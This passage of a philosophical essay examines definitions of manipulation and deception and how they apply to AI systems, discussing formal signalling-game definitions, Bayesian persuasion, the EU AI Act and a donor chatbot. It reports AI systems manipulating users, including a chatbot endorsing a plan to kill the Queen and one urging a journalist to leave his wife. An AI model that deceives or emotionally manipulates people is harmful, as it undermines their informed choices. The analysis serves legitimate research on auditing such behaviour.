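For an emotion whose strength one could measure, the account can be written as a comparison of distances. Let *x* be the strength of the target's emotion now, *y* the strength that the influencer is trying to produce, and *s* the ideal strength. The attempt is manipulative if

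|y − s| > |x − s|

Suppose Smith is trying to raise Jones's anger from 4 to 6 on a 10-point scale. If the ideal level is 7, he is moving Jones closer to it. If the ideal level is 3, he is moving Jones further from it and is acting manipulatively.

The verdict thus depends on who sets *s*. Noggle considers an objective standard, the target's own standard and the influencer's standard, and he chooses the influencer's. One reason is that lying works the same way, since people lie when they assert something they disbelieve, even if it turns out to be true. The other is that people should be able to tell whether they are breaking a rule against manipulation, and they can be sure only of what they themselves consider ideal for the other person.

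This choice has uncomfortable consequences. A sincere racist who stirs up racial fear doesn't manipulate anyone, because he thinks the fear is appropriate. Neither does an advertiser who believes in the associations an advertisement creates. Noggle accepts both results and points out that we can criticize them for other reasons. Jason Hanna and Cass Sunstein, by contrast, hold that the mental state must be objectively faulty. Barnhill thinks we use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point.

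The influencer's standard fits many AI systems poorly. Smith has an opinion about how angry Jones should be, but a recommender trained on clicks may contain nothing equivalent, in which case it cannot violate its own standard. An objective standard avoids this problem, but an auditor applying it must decide how much anger a news story deserves. Noggle rejected the objective standard partly because reasonable people disagree about such things. The objective standard is easiest to apply to factual beliefs, since an auditor can often check whether they are true.

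Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's account but argues that it is too broad. One of her counterexamples is an adviser who tells a president, truthfully, that invading a country will help him win re-election. The adviser knows that this is a terrible motive for a war, so he is moving the president away from an ideal. Barnhill still sees this as advice rather than manipulation, because it appeals to the president's self-interest. She therefore adds that the target must fall short of ideals in ways that typically are not in the target's self-interest, or are unlikely to be in the present context. She includes "typically" to allow for the patient with the heart medicine, who benefits from being manipulated.

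She also excludes lying and intimidation and admits that readers may find these exclusions ad hoc. The definition she published in 2014 omits the draft's references to intention and to the manipulator's own ideals, so it is easier to apply to software.

In another pair of Barnhill's cases, a homeowner bakes cookies before showing the house to buyers, and a baker puts fresh cookies by an open window. Both use the smell to sell something, but Barnhill calls only the homeowner manipulative, since the smell of cookies is a bad reason to buy a house and a good reason to buy cookies. The idea of a faulty mental state separates these cases, which a definition based on incentives, intent or the psychological process would have trouble telling apart.

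### Pressure

Some of Irving's tactics can work even if nothing is wrong with Tonya's mental states. If he threatens to sulk, she may correctly predict that he will, feel no more concern about it than it deserves, and give in because refusing isn't worth an evening of sulking. Irving hasn't tricked her, but many people would still call the threat manipulative. On the pressure account, it is manipulative because he has made refusing unpleasant for her.

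Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version of this account in their 1986 book on informed consent, which the encyclopedia entry quotes. In their example, a physician lets a patient know that refusing a drug would upset the physician. The patient is intimidated and agrees for the sake of a better relationship, without being convinced that taking the drug is best. Refusing would have been awkward and difficult, but not overwhelmingly so. Faden and her colleagues place manipulation between persuasion, which exerts no such control, and coercion, which the patient could hardly resist. Joel Feinberg similarly arranges influences on a spectrum of force from compulsion to simple requests, with manipulation between coercive pressure and persuasion.

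Classifying cases on a spectrum requires boundaries. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver suggest an upper one, calling an incentive coercive if it is so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist it. The lower boundary is harder to find. Kenton and colleagues require only that the human faces a cost from the system for not doing what it says. A tutoring program that won't unlock the next lesson until the student finishes the current one imposes such a cost and benefits when she complies, so it satisfies their definition. They set no upper limit either, so a robber's chatbot that threatened violence would also satisfy it.

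Joel Rudinow, whose "or" definition Kenton and colleagues cite as a model, has a narrower condition. He counts pressure as manipulative only if the influencer aims it at a supposed weakness that will make the target unable to resist. Under that condition, the locked lesson would not be manipulative for most students, but it would be if the program used it because it had detected that a particular student couldn't bear to leave a task unfinished.

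Most philosophers who discuss pressure say only that it is one form of manipulation. Some manipulation plainly involves no pressure, as when Iago leads Othello to believe that Desdemona is unfaithful.

### Looking for a single account

A definition can cover both trickery and pressure by joining them with "or", as Rudinow's does and as Kenton and colleagues' does. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), a blog post about digital influence, objects that such lists do not explain what the forms have in common or why they should all receive the same moral response. It adds that a list is hard to turn into design advice, since making an influence transparent could conflict with preventing harm.

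The practical objection is weaker than the theoretical one. Car safety rules also cover several unrelated dangers, and engineers manage the conflicts between them. A list even helps auditors, who can see which condition a system met and therefore what to fix. But a list without a common principle gives no guidance about new cases, such as a kind of influence that only software can exert.

Noggle's 2025 book proposes a common principle, the Mistake Account, which holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery gets the target to adopt a faulty mental state. Pressure gets the target to choose, through weakness of will (akrasia), against her own judgment of what would be best. His 1996 paper already treated temptation this way, using the example of Satan reminding the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread.

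The account works well for a father who knows he should not buy his son a new phone but gives in after the twentieth request because he can't stand another one. It works less well for a father who calmly decides that the phone is worth a quiet month. He has weighed his options and acted on his judgment, so he has made no obvious mistake. Yet the son may have done and intended the same thing in both families. Noggle could reply that the second father responded to an incentive and was not manipulated. That may be right, but it means giving up the ordinary view that nagging is also manipulative when it works this way. The encyclopedia entry identifies the claim about weakness of will as the key question for the theory and cites Shlomo Cohen's criticism of it.

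Other philosophers think the common element in manipulation is the target's relation to reasons. Moti Gorin defines manipulation as a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The target may still reason perfectly. For example, a politician might choose arguments only by how well they did in polls. Some of the arguments may be sound, and voters may follow them correctly, but their soundness played no part in his choice.

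Massimo Renzo's definition requires more than that. Manipulators must intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons, so that the targets either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. Manipulators exploit the target's reasoning rather than bypass it. Othello, for example, reasons from the evidence Iago has arranged for him, as Iago's plan requires. Renzo's definition also covers the patient who takes his medicine to please the nurse rather than for the sake of his heart, because he does the right thing for the wrong reason.

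Both views need an account of which reasons count. The president whose adviser recommends a war is responding well to reasons of self-interest but badly to moral ones, so he may have been manipulated if moral reasons count, but not if only self-interest does. Deciding whose ideals determine a faulty mental state raises much the same difficulty.

Gorin and Renzo also require the influencer to act deliberately, but Michael Klenk does not. On Klenk's view, a manipulator wants the target to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method used reveals reasons for it to the target. This makes manipulation a kind of carelessness, which is much easier to attribute to software than a plan to lead someone astray.

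The Cardiff University post illustrates the appeal of this view with A/B testing, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different users at random and keeps the one that performs better. Software can run the whole process and install the winner automatically, so a designer who only wanted a "good" page may end up with one that exploits its visitors. A definition that requires an intention to mislead excludes this case because nobody intended the exploitation. Klenk's account includes it because the test selected for sales or traffic, regardless of whether the page helped anyone see a reason to buy.

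One could test a trained system for this kind of indifference. Suppose a recommender chooses between two posts that would each get 50 clicks from 100 users, but only one gives readers good grounds for what it claims. If the recommender picks both kinds of post equally often across many such pairs, its choices don't depend on whether a post reveals reasons. Someone has to judge what counts as good grounds, but the test doesn't require knowing what the system intends.

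However, indifference is very common. The baker with the open window probably never considers whether the smell reveals a reason to buy cookies, and a recommender that selects for clicks rather than good grounds would count as indifferent even when it happened to show an accurate and useful article. A defender of the account has to accept that these are manipulation or add a further condition, such as an effect on the target. Iago raises the opposite problem. He cares a great deal about whether Othello sees the real reasons, because he wants to hide them. To classify him as a manipulator, the account has to treat a lack of concern *to* reveal reasons as sufficient, even when the influencer is anxious to conceal them.

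*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* defines what it is to undergo manipulation, and leaves the influencer out of the definition. Manipulated behaviour is behaviour that an injustice explains. Technology can enable injustice without having agency or intentions, so on this account it can also lead to manipulated behaviour. Anyone who wants to apply the account to a recommender needs a theory of which influences are unjust, and people disagree about that at least as much as they do about manipulation.

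### Doing without a definition

The many counterexamples may suggest that manipulation has no precise definition. Felicia Ackerman argues that it is "combinatorily vague". She lists features associated with manipulation, including shrewdness, deceptiveness, ulterior motives, playing on non-rational impulses and making it awkward to say no. None of these is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. Some combinations are sufficient, but there is no sharp line between them and the combinations that are not. Barnhill finds this view tempting, though she proposes a definition of her own.

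Cohen's 2025 book develops a similar view in more detail. He thinks that we see an influence as manipulation when it seems apt to describe it as operating a person like a mechanism. How apt that is depends on several features:

- whether the influencer intends to influence the target in this mechanical way;
- whether the influence works by "getting into the target's head";
- whether it exploits psychological vulnerabilities;
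- how far it lacks transparency;
- whether it has effects that the target doesn't want;
- how far it departs from what we would expect in the situation.

Many of these come in degrees, so influences lie on a continuum from clear cases of manipulation to clear cases of something else.

Others think we may not need a definition even if one exists. Sophie Gibert argues that we can answer the important moral questions without one, because manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. In later work, Barnhill recommends identifying the feature that led someone to complain of manipulation and asking whether influence with that feature is objectionable. For the cookies in the house, we would ask whether it is acceptable to use smell to help sell a house, and we would not need the word "manipulation" to answer.

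This is good advice for judging a single practice. It is less helpful for developers, who have to decide in advance which features to look for across millions of conversations. They could use Barnhill's method to list those features, but the list would be very like a definition whose conditions are joined by "or".

Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, has a different reason for doubt. He wants a concept of manipulation precise enough to build into the motives of a very capable future AI, but human goals are unsettled and other people can change them. We call some of these changes "counsel" and others "manipulation", and Byrnes suspects that no principled boundary separates the two.

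Byrnes explains this by arguing that the everyday concept of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the action back to Bob's will and treat Ahmed as his instrument. When we say someone acted freely, we trace the action to their will and stop there, as if nothing had caused it. But everyone's desires have causes, including biology and circumstances. The better an AI can predict how a person will react to each thing it might say, the less sense it makes to ask whether the person's decision really began with them. We also choose our words for influence by whether we approve of it, and Byrnes notes that people who are good at influencing others tend to think of themselves as inspiring or charismatic.

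Byrnes then considers several formal replacements. Max Harms proposes comparing what a person values with what they would have valued if the AI had done nothing, and penalizing any difference. He offers this only as a stopgap, since it would discourage the AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. Another proposal counts influence as manipulation if it moves people away from what they would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. Byrnes takes this more seriously but doubts that such reflection has a well-defined result, and he does not know how to train an AI to care about it.

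A third proposal is that the AI should provide information without caring what the person ends up wanting. This resembles the training methods that remove a system's incentive to affect people's minds. Byrnes objects because he thinks an AI can't successfully explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands it, and what people understand affects what they want. The problem is similar to the one in the bettor example, where the bettor lost the honest advice along with the dishonest reports.

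One commenter argues that the boundary is real. A general problem-solver divides problems into smaller ones, and it would work badly if the parts handling these kept overwriting each other's goals. The commenter concludes that any successful general intelligence must have some way for its parts to work together without manipulating each other. This may be a natural concept we could discover, though the commenter admits that the argument doesn't identify it. Byrnes answers that human minds don't have separate parts in such a literal sense, because a person working on a smaller task usually keeps the larger goal in mind.

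Byrnes's view of free will does not by itself defeat a definition based on faulty mental states, because whether Ahmed's belief about the button is false doesn't depend on whether his will is uncaused. Byrnes's argument is much stronger against the standards for desires. Noggle's ideal is for people's desires to match what they believe there is most reason to do, but a persuasive AI could change both the desires and the belief, and the new desires would then meet the standard. Ahmed's belief can be checked against the facts about the button, but there may be nothing comparable for checking a change in someone's deepest goals.

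### What a formal test could still measure

If Cohen is right, a formal test can still report degrees of manipulation. The simplest version scores each feature from 0 to 1 and takes the average. Suppose we use only three of his features, with invented scores: lack of transparency, exploitation of a vulnerability, and unwanted effects. A nagging teenager gets 0, 0.6 and 0.6, which average 0.4. Friends who secretly plan a surprise party the target will love get 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.33. The averages are close, although only the nagging looks manipulative.

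Ackerman's point about combinations suggests what went wrong. Secrecy may matter mainly when it helps someone exploit a weakness. If *t* is the score for lack of transparency and *v* the score for exploiting a vulnerability, one could use

score = v × (1 + t) / 2

The party then scores 0 and the nagging 0.3, while someone who secretly exploits a weakness to the full scores 1. We chose this formula because it gives the results we wanted for these cases, so it needs testing on others, just as a definition does. It already fails on a complete lie that relies on no particular vulnerability, which scores 0.

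Even with a score, someone who has to decide whether to block a message or fine a company still needs a boundary, but it can depend on the purpose. A developer choosing conversations for human review can set it low, while a legislator might set it high. Sunstein's proposal for a legal right against manipulation has a similar advantage, since he thinks an approximate definition is enough if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate.

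For many purposes, reporting an influence's features separately would be better than reporting a single number. Sapir Handelman's account suits this because it places an influence on three dimensions: how much pressure it exerts, how close it comes to outright lying, and how much control it gives the influencer. A threat to sulk and a misleading advertisement could have the same total score but require different remedies. Separate scores also let two annotators who disagree about whether a conversation is manipulative find out whether they disagree about what happened in it or about how much each feature matters.

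## Where deception and manipulation come apart

An auditor who looks for manipulation by checking a chatbot's statements for falsehoods would miss a sincere threat to sulk, while checking only for pressure and exploited weaknesses would miss a plain lie told to a calm, sensible person. Whether one check could replace the other depends on how deception and manipulation are related. Deception is easier to define than manipulation. Carroll and colleagues find broad agreement that a deceiver intends to cause a belief that the deceiver thinks is false, and formal definitions start from that intention.

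### Reading deception from behaviour

Sahbane and colleagues, who devised the betting game, use a definition of deception for structural causal games. These are causal influence diagrams with several agents and stated probabilities. Each agent follows a policy, a rule for what to do given what it has observed. A signaller S deceives a target T about a statement φ if three conditions hold:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
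2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

The definition can be applied without access to anyone's mind. T believes φ if T acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. S intends an outcome if S would have been content with another policy had that outcome been guaranteed, much as in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account.

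In their example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. It knows its type and either defends or retreats. The target sees only this action and then decides whether to attack. The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller earns 2 if the target does not attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. If the target attacks only when the signaller retreats, the signaller's payoffs are as follows.

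| Signaller's type | Defends, no attack | Retreats, attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 |
| Weak | 2 | 1 |

Both types of signaller do better by defending, so both always defend. The target therefore learns nothing about the signaller's type, and its best reply is to stay away, which is right nine times in ten. Neither side can gain if only it changes its policy.

Now suppose the signaller is weak. The target stays away. It would have done the same if it had observed that the signaller was strong, but it would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak. By the behavioural test, the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

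The test for intent compares the signaller's policy of always defending with the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak. Always defending earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 on average, and honesty earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If the target were never going to attack, honesty would earn 3, and the signaller would switch to it. The signaller therefore intends the target to stay away.

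The third condition, that the signaller does not believe it is strong, also holds. A weak signaller has seen that it is weak, but it would defend whether it was weak or strong, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about its own strength. (Sahbane and colleagues write here that it does not believe it is weak. Their definition needs "strong", but both statements are true by their test.) The signaller therefore deceives the target in one round out of ten.

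In this definition, the intent concerns the target's *decision*. Definitions in logic usually attach it to the belief instead. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, compares several of these with the conditions that philosophers have proposed, and rates this definition of lying most highly:

Cᵢⱼp ∧ Bᵢ¬p ∧ IᵢBⱼp

Speaker *i* lies to *j* when *i* tells *j* that *p*, believes that *p* is false, and intends *j* to believe it. The behavioural definition of deception is also looser about the speaker's belief. Suppose an estate agent praises a flat by describing how happy the last tenants were, though he never met them and has no belief about whether they were happy. He doesn't meet the second condition for lying, but he can still meet the third condition for deception, which concerns the speaker's belief.

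### A definition without intent

Kenton and colleagues adapt their definition of deception from Searcy and Nowicki's work on animal communication. A signal is deceptive if the receiver registers something, Y, and responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X, but X is false. A bird that gives an alarm call when there is no hawk, and then eats the food the others leave behind, meets this definition whatever its mental state. They call this *functional* deception. Like their definition of manipulation, it requires benefit but not intent.

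They considered counting every unreliable signal as deceptive, but thought this would cover too much. They also made one change to the biological definition, allowing that withholding a signal can deceive. People expect an AI system to cooperate with them, whereas animals competing for food or mates do not expect help from each other. Icard and Fervari (2024), in *Beyond the Spell*, follow a stricter tradition that distinguishes hiding something, which takes an action, from withholding it.

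The weak signaller also deceives under the functional definition, since its opponent's staying away benefits it and would be appropriate only if it were strong. The two definitions disagree about sincere mistakes. A weak signaller might misjudge its own strength and defend because it thinks it is strong. If it would have retreated had it known the truth, then it believes the false statement itself, and the behavioural definition does not count its defence as deception. The functional definition does, because the false signal still benefits the signaller.

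Under Kenton and colleagues' definitions, almost all deception is also manipulation, because a false belief counts as a faulty mental state. Manipulation covers much more, since fear or pressure can produce a response that benefits the system even when the person believes nothing false.

### Whether one contains the other

Philosophers disagree about how deception and manipulation are related. Robert Goodin and, more recently, Radim Bělohrad hold that all manipulation is deceptive. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville call deception "covert manipulation". Most accounts based on faulty mental states also imply that deception is a form of manipulation, although Barnhill's avoids this by excluding lies. Shlomo Cohen argues in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (2023) that the two only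 partly overlap.

Bělohrad argues that manipulators never make their true intentions plain, and that this deceives their targets by giving them false beliefs about those intentions. Cohen rejects both claims.

He argues against the first with the example of a mother who reminds her daughter how hard it was to raise her, to change a trivial decision that is none of the mother's business. The daughter sees exactly what her mother is doing but gives in anyway. She has no false belief about her mother's intentions or about how much the decision matters. She also has no false belief under the behavioural definition. She acts as though the decision would seriously wrong her mother, but she doesn't count as believing this, because she already knows it is false and gives in regardless.

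Bělohrad replies that a target may see through manipulation, but the manipulator could not announce it and still succeed. Cohen answers that the guilt comes from the mother's performance, and a performance can work on someone who understands it. He also cites open-label placebos, inert pills that can help patients who know what they are taking. This example is weaker because a doctor who explains the pill and gets the patient's agreement has not obviously manipulated anyone, even if a researcher would call the pill an experimental manipulation.

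Bělohrad also suggests that when the target recognizes the influence and gives in, it is coercion rather than manipulation. Cohen points out that an adulterer could then escape blame by proving that the seduction was open. Drug companies also send attractive sales representatives to doctors, who know why they have come. Cohen infers from the companies' continued spending that the tactic works, but nobody would say that the doctors were coerced into prescribing. Knowing about an influence also usually makes it easier to resist, so it would be strange if openness turned manipulation into coercion.

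Bělohrad confuses ignorance with error in the second step of the argument. James Edwin Mahon, whom Cohen quotes, says that preventing someone from acquiring a true belief keeps them ignorant but does not deceive them. Thomas Carson allows that withholding information can deceive if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to provide it. When Kenton and colleagues change the biological definition, they in effect assume that such an expectation always exists between people and AI systems.

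Mahon's distinction also raises a doubt about whether the signaller in the signalling game deceives the target. The target starts out thinking the signaller is strong with probability 0.9. Strong and weak signallers both defend, so the probability is still 0.9 afterwards. The signaller has kept the target from learning the truth but has not moved it towards a false belief. Heidenreich reports a wider view, held by Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, on which keeping someone from acquiring a belief can also be deception.

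Cohen's most debatable example is a company that makes its tranquillizers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers come to believe, falsely, that the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones. Cohen calls this manipulation without deception, because colouring a pill isn't an assertion. But the behavioural definition counts it as deception, because the company wants customers to act on a false belief that it does not share. Heidenreich's estate agent can likewise deceive a client by dressing like an expert, because the clothes serve as evidence. The pills differ from the clothes only if the colour affects customers without their treating it as evidence. The mother's guilt trip supports Cohen's view better, because it works without any false belief.

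### True statements about plane crashes

If I don't want you to board a plane, I can tell you about recent crashes. Carroll and colleagues use this example to show that manipulation can rely on true statements. They say such statements have false implicatures, meaning the statements suggest something false without asserting it.

A traveller who concludes that flying has become dangerous has formed a false belief, and if I know it is false, I have deceived her without lying. Heidenreich's estate agent does the same when he truthfully remarks that the parquet is shining brightly, hoping the client will infer that it is of high quality. The traveller example shows that manipulation doesn't require a lie, but this version of it still involves deception.

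Suppose a nervous traveller knows that crashes are extremely rare, and I tell her about three of them. Her estimate of the risk does not change, but she can't stop picturing the wreckage, and she stays at home. Her fear is out of proportion to the danger, so on Noggle's account I have manipulated her if I also think it is disproportionate. It is much less clear that I have deceived her, because she may not have formed a false belief.

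Whether the behavioural definition counts her as believing a statement depends on which statement we test. She does not count as believing that plane crashes are common, because she knows this is false and stays at home anyway. But she would board this plane if she could somehow observe that it would land safely, and would stay at home if she observed that it would crash. Since she stays at home, she counts as believing that it will crash, although she would sincerely deny it. The same test implies that everyone who buys fire insurance believes their house will burn down.

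*Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues* (Brännström, Sakama and Nieves, 2025) avoids this difficulty by representing beliefs separately from actions. Its definition of manipulation requires a change in the target's belief, an intention to cause that change, and concealment. It defines honesty separately, by what the speaker believes. A speaker is truthful about a statement it believes, lies about one it disbelieves, and bluffs about one on which it has no view.

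The analysis applies the definition to a real conversation in which a chatbot told a man that his plan to kill the Queen was wise. When he asked why, it answered that he was very well trained. The analysis assumes that the chatbot believed the first remark was false and had no view on the second. The first remark changes the man's belief, but at that point it counts only as a lie. The exchange counts as manipulation once the second remark removes his doubt without his seeing how it bears on whether the plan is wise. Lying alone is therefore not enough for manipulation under this definition, and a truthful speaker could manipulate, as Cohen's view implies. The analysis stipulates the beliefs in the example rather than measuring them.

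### Bluffs, magic tricks and white lies

Bluffing in games looks like deception without manipulation. A poker player with a weak hand bets heavily, and an opponent with a better hand folds. The opponent acts as though the bluffer's hand were strong, which is what the bluffer wanted, so the behavioural conditions hold just as they do for the weak signaller. But the bluff doesn't seem manipulative, because both players agreed to play a game in which people bluff.

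Carroll and colleagues count an influence as persuasion if people know about it and assent to it. The bluff could qualify under this rule, which would be hard to reconcile with their view that all deception is manipulation. They could reply that the opponent knows players bluff but not that *this* bet is a bluff, so the influence is still covert. The bluff would then be manipulation that the players have agreed to tolerate. This reply is reasonable because the agreement may explain why bluffing isn't wrong even if it is manipulation.

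People who go to see a magician agree to be fooled. In the French Drop, which Icard and Fervari analyse, the magician pretends to pass a coin from her left hand to her right while hiding it in the left. The spectators believe that the coin is in her right hand. But while they only watch, they make no decision that depends on where it is, so under the behavioural test they have no such belief until someone asks them to pick a hand.

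White lies show the same gap. Suppose a guest sleeps badly but tells his host that he slept wonderfully, only to spare her feelings. She believes him, so in the ordinary sense he has deceived her. But he isn't trying to get her to decide anything, so the first behavioural condition fails. If she would have made the same breakfast either way, her behaviour doesn't show that she believes him either. Kenton and colleagues deliberately include white lies because they want to know when an AI system's statements are untrue, even if they are kind. However, their definition still requires a response that benefits the system, and without one they would classify the false statement as an error.

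The white lie is a better counterexample than the bluff to the claim that all deception is manipulation. The host clearly has a false belief and has not agreed to any game, yet the guest isn't steering her towards anything. The lie still counts as manipulative on accounts such as Noggle's, where changing a person's beliefs is enough for manipulation. The drawback of this view is that it also classifies a great deal of ordinary politeness as manipulation.

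### The honest prosecutor

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who, unlike the deceivers discussed so far, hides nothing and still gets a judge to convict innocent people. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty.

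The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The judge knows what he chose, and the law obliges him to report the full result. Without an investigation, she always acquits. With one that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 percent of defendants. His best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three out of seven innocent defendants. In 100 cases, the results are:

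| | Report points to guilt, judge convicts | Report points to innocence, judge acquits |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

The report points to guilt in 60 of 100 cases, and the defendant is guilty in 30 of those 60, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The conviction rate rises from 0 to 60 percent, although she knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Her beliefs are right on average. She assigns guilt a probability of 0.5 in 60 percent of cases and 0 in the rest, which averages to 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0), the actual share of guilty defendants. But the investigation does not help her, because she decides 70 of 100 cases correctly with it and would also get 70 right by acquitting everyone.

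At exactly 0.5 the judge is indifferent, and the model assumes that she then convicts. This assumption has little effect on the result. If the report pointed to guilt for 29 innocent defendants instead of 30, she would have a definite reason to convict, and the conviction rate would be 59 percent. A real judge would presumably require a probability above 0.5. The highest possible conviction rate is 0.3 divided by the probability she requires, as long as that probability is above 0.3. A judge who requires 0.9 still convicts a third of all defendants, including about three innocent people for every 100 defendants. Robertson finds that the prosecutor benefits even when the judge is extremely averse to convicting the innocent, provided that the prosecutor does not underestimate this aversion.

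Now consider one of the 30 innocent people whom the judge convicts, and take φ to be "the defendant is guilty".

- **Intent.** The prosecutor could have chosen the investigation that always reveals the truth. If the judge were going to convict anyway, he would have been just as content with that one, so he intentionally causes the conviction.
- **False belief.** The judge convicts, as she would if she had observed guilt, and she would have acquitted if she had observed innocence. By the behavioural test she believes that the defendant is guilty, which is false.
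- **The prosecutor's belief.** He wants a conviction in either case, and with the judge's way of responding held fixed, the same investigation serves him best whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. His choice does not depend on φ, so by the test he does not believe it.

All three conditions hold, so the definition counts a truthful, openly designed investigation as deception. Yet after the report, the judge and the prosecutor both correctly think that the probability of guilt is 0.5. Under the test, the judge has a belief that the prosecutor lacks, but only because guilt affects what she wants to do and not what he wants to do. The test treats a reasonable decision under uncertainty as a belief, as it does with the decision to buy fire insurance.

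One can also infer degrees of belief from behaviour by varying the stakes. In the signalling game, suppose the reward for attacking a weak signaller rises from 1 to *b*. Attacking then earns 0.1 × *b* on average and staying away earns 0.9, so a target who thinks the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 will attack once *b* exceeds 9. A target who is certain that the signaller is strong will never attack. A definition of deception could then require the deceiver to make the target more confident of something false than the evidence warrants. Neither the prosecutor nor the weak signaller would deceive anyone under that definition, but a signaller would deceive a target that took the defence as proof of strength.

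The repaired definition would exclude few AI systems, however. The judge knows how the prosecutor chose the investigation, and she discounts its result accordingly. But someone who asks a chatbot about a product usually doesn't know how the chatbot selects facts, so even true ones could make them overconfident.

Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the sender in their model as acting "with the intent of manipulating" the receiver's action. The prosecutor's conduct would not count as manipulation under most definitions, because he hides nothing, the judge reasons perfectly, and the model rules out any pressure on her. But he chose the evidence for its effect on the verdict, whether or not it would reveal the truth. He may well be manipulating her on Gorin's view, which holds that manipulation deliberately fails to track reasons. The case is therefore deception without manipulation under the behavioural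 definition of deception and a definition of manipulation that requires concealment, but manipulation without deception under the repaired definition of deception and Gorin's definition of manipulation.

### The two terms in the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act names manipulation and deception separately, covering subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The wording that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 requires that the technique cause or be likely to cause significant harm, impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. White lies and poker bluffs would rarely meet these conditions. Because the article joins the techniques with "or", a technique that fits two of the terms is treated the same as one that fits only one, but a harmful technique that fits none of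 them is not covered.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman, 2023) examines that wording and proposes a definition for each term. It defines deception as an intentional act that creates a false or misleading impression of the system's own goals, capabilities, operations or effects, with the aim of distorting the user's understanding, preferences or behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that lies about a medicine would not obviously meet this definition, because the lie is about the medicine, not the system. However, the paper does include false claims about what the system knows, which might cover this case.

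They use incentive, intent and covertness as the criteria for manipulation, taken from the early version of Carroll and colleagues' paper. But they object to tying manipulation closely to covertness, and give guilt trips as a counterexample. They call covertness a good proxy that can backfire. Yet the test they recommend is designed to detect highly covert influence, so it would miss guilt trips.

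Franklin and colleagues favour a broad definition of "subliminal" that covers influence when the person is likely to be unaware of its existence, workings or effects. Most covert influence would then already count as subliminal, and influence through false impressions would count as deceptive. Only the word "manipulative" could cover a chatbot that openly used guilt to keep a lonely user from logging off, but a definition of manipulation that requires covertness would exclude it.

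The distinction also affects remedies. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, finds that definitions of manipulation in medicine, politics and law share an element of "deception or trickery". If manipulation required deception, telling people the truth about a system should do much to protect them. But Krook argues that telling users they are talking to an AI does not stop them from becoming emotionally attached to it, and may even increase their trust. His examples include a journalist whom Bing's chatbot encouraged to leave his wife after declaring its love for him, even though the journalist already knew he was talking to a chatbot.

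## Emotional appeals that contain no falsehood

Suppose a charity runs a chatbot for potential donors, and a donor comes to it intending to give £10. The chatbot tells her the true story of Leila, a seven-year-old whom the charity treated for malnutrition. It also tells her, truthfully, that gifts go into a general fund and not to any one child. The donor gives £50. Leila's case is typical of the charity's work, but the chatbot earns reward for donations, and it chose her story because it makes people sad and sad people give more.

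None of this is deception, because the donor has no false belief about Leila. She may give as though the money were going to Leila, but under the behavioural test she doesn't believe that it is, because she gives £50 even though she knows it isn't.

The definitions based on the influencer are less favourable to the chatbot. It has a control incentive over the donor's pity, and it intends to affect that pity. If a dull account of the fund's work would move her just as much, the chatbot would have no reason to prefer the story. Whether the influence is concealed depends on how much she has to know. She knows that a charity wants her money and that the story is sad. She probably doesn't know that software selected the story for its effect on gifts, which makes the influence covert by Carroll and colleagues' standard. It isn't covert under Leturc and Bonnet's logic, because the chatbot does nothing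 to keep her from finding out.

On Klenk's view, the chatbot manipulates the donor even though the story gives her a good reason to donate, because the chatbot would have told any other story that worked equally well. On Renzo's definition, whether it manipulates her depends on why the story moves her to give. If the story helps her grasp what hunger does to the children the fund treats, she gives for the right reason. If she gives in order to help Leila in particular, she may be doing the right thing for the wrong reason.

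She would lose nothing by refusing, so there is no pressure. The remaining possibilities are that her pity bypassed her reason or that the pity itself was faulty.

### Smoking warnings and the reply about emotions

If emotion counts as non-rational, a true story that appeals to emotion bypasses reason, and so does a gruesome picture that discourages a smoker who already knew the facts from smoking. The bioethicist J. S. Blumenthal-Barby uses such pictures as an example of influence that isn't obviously manipulative, but Kenton and colleagues accept that their own definition counts them as manipulation.

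The reply that feelings can be part of good reasoning fits this example well. A smoker who knows that his habit may kill him and feels nothing about it has not fully taken in what he knows. The picture makes his fear match the danger, much as a clear chart might correct his estimate of the risk. Similarly, the donor may have planned to give £10 because "malnutrition" was only a word to her. If so, the story helped her better understand the reasons she already had.

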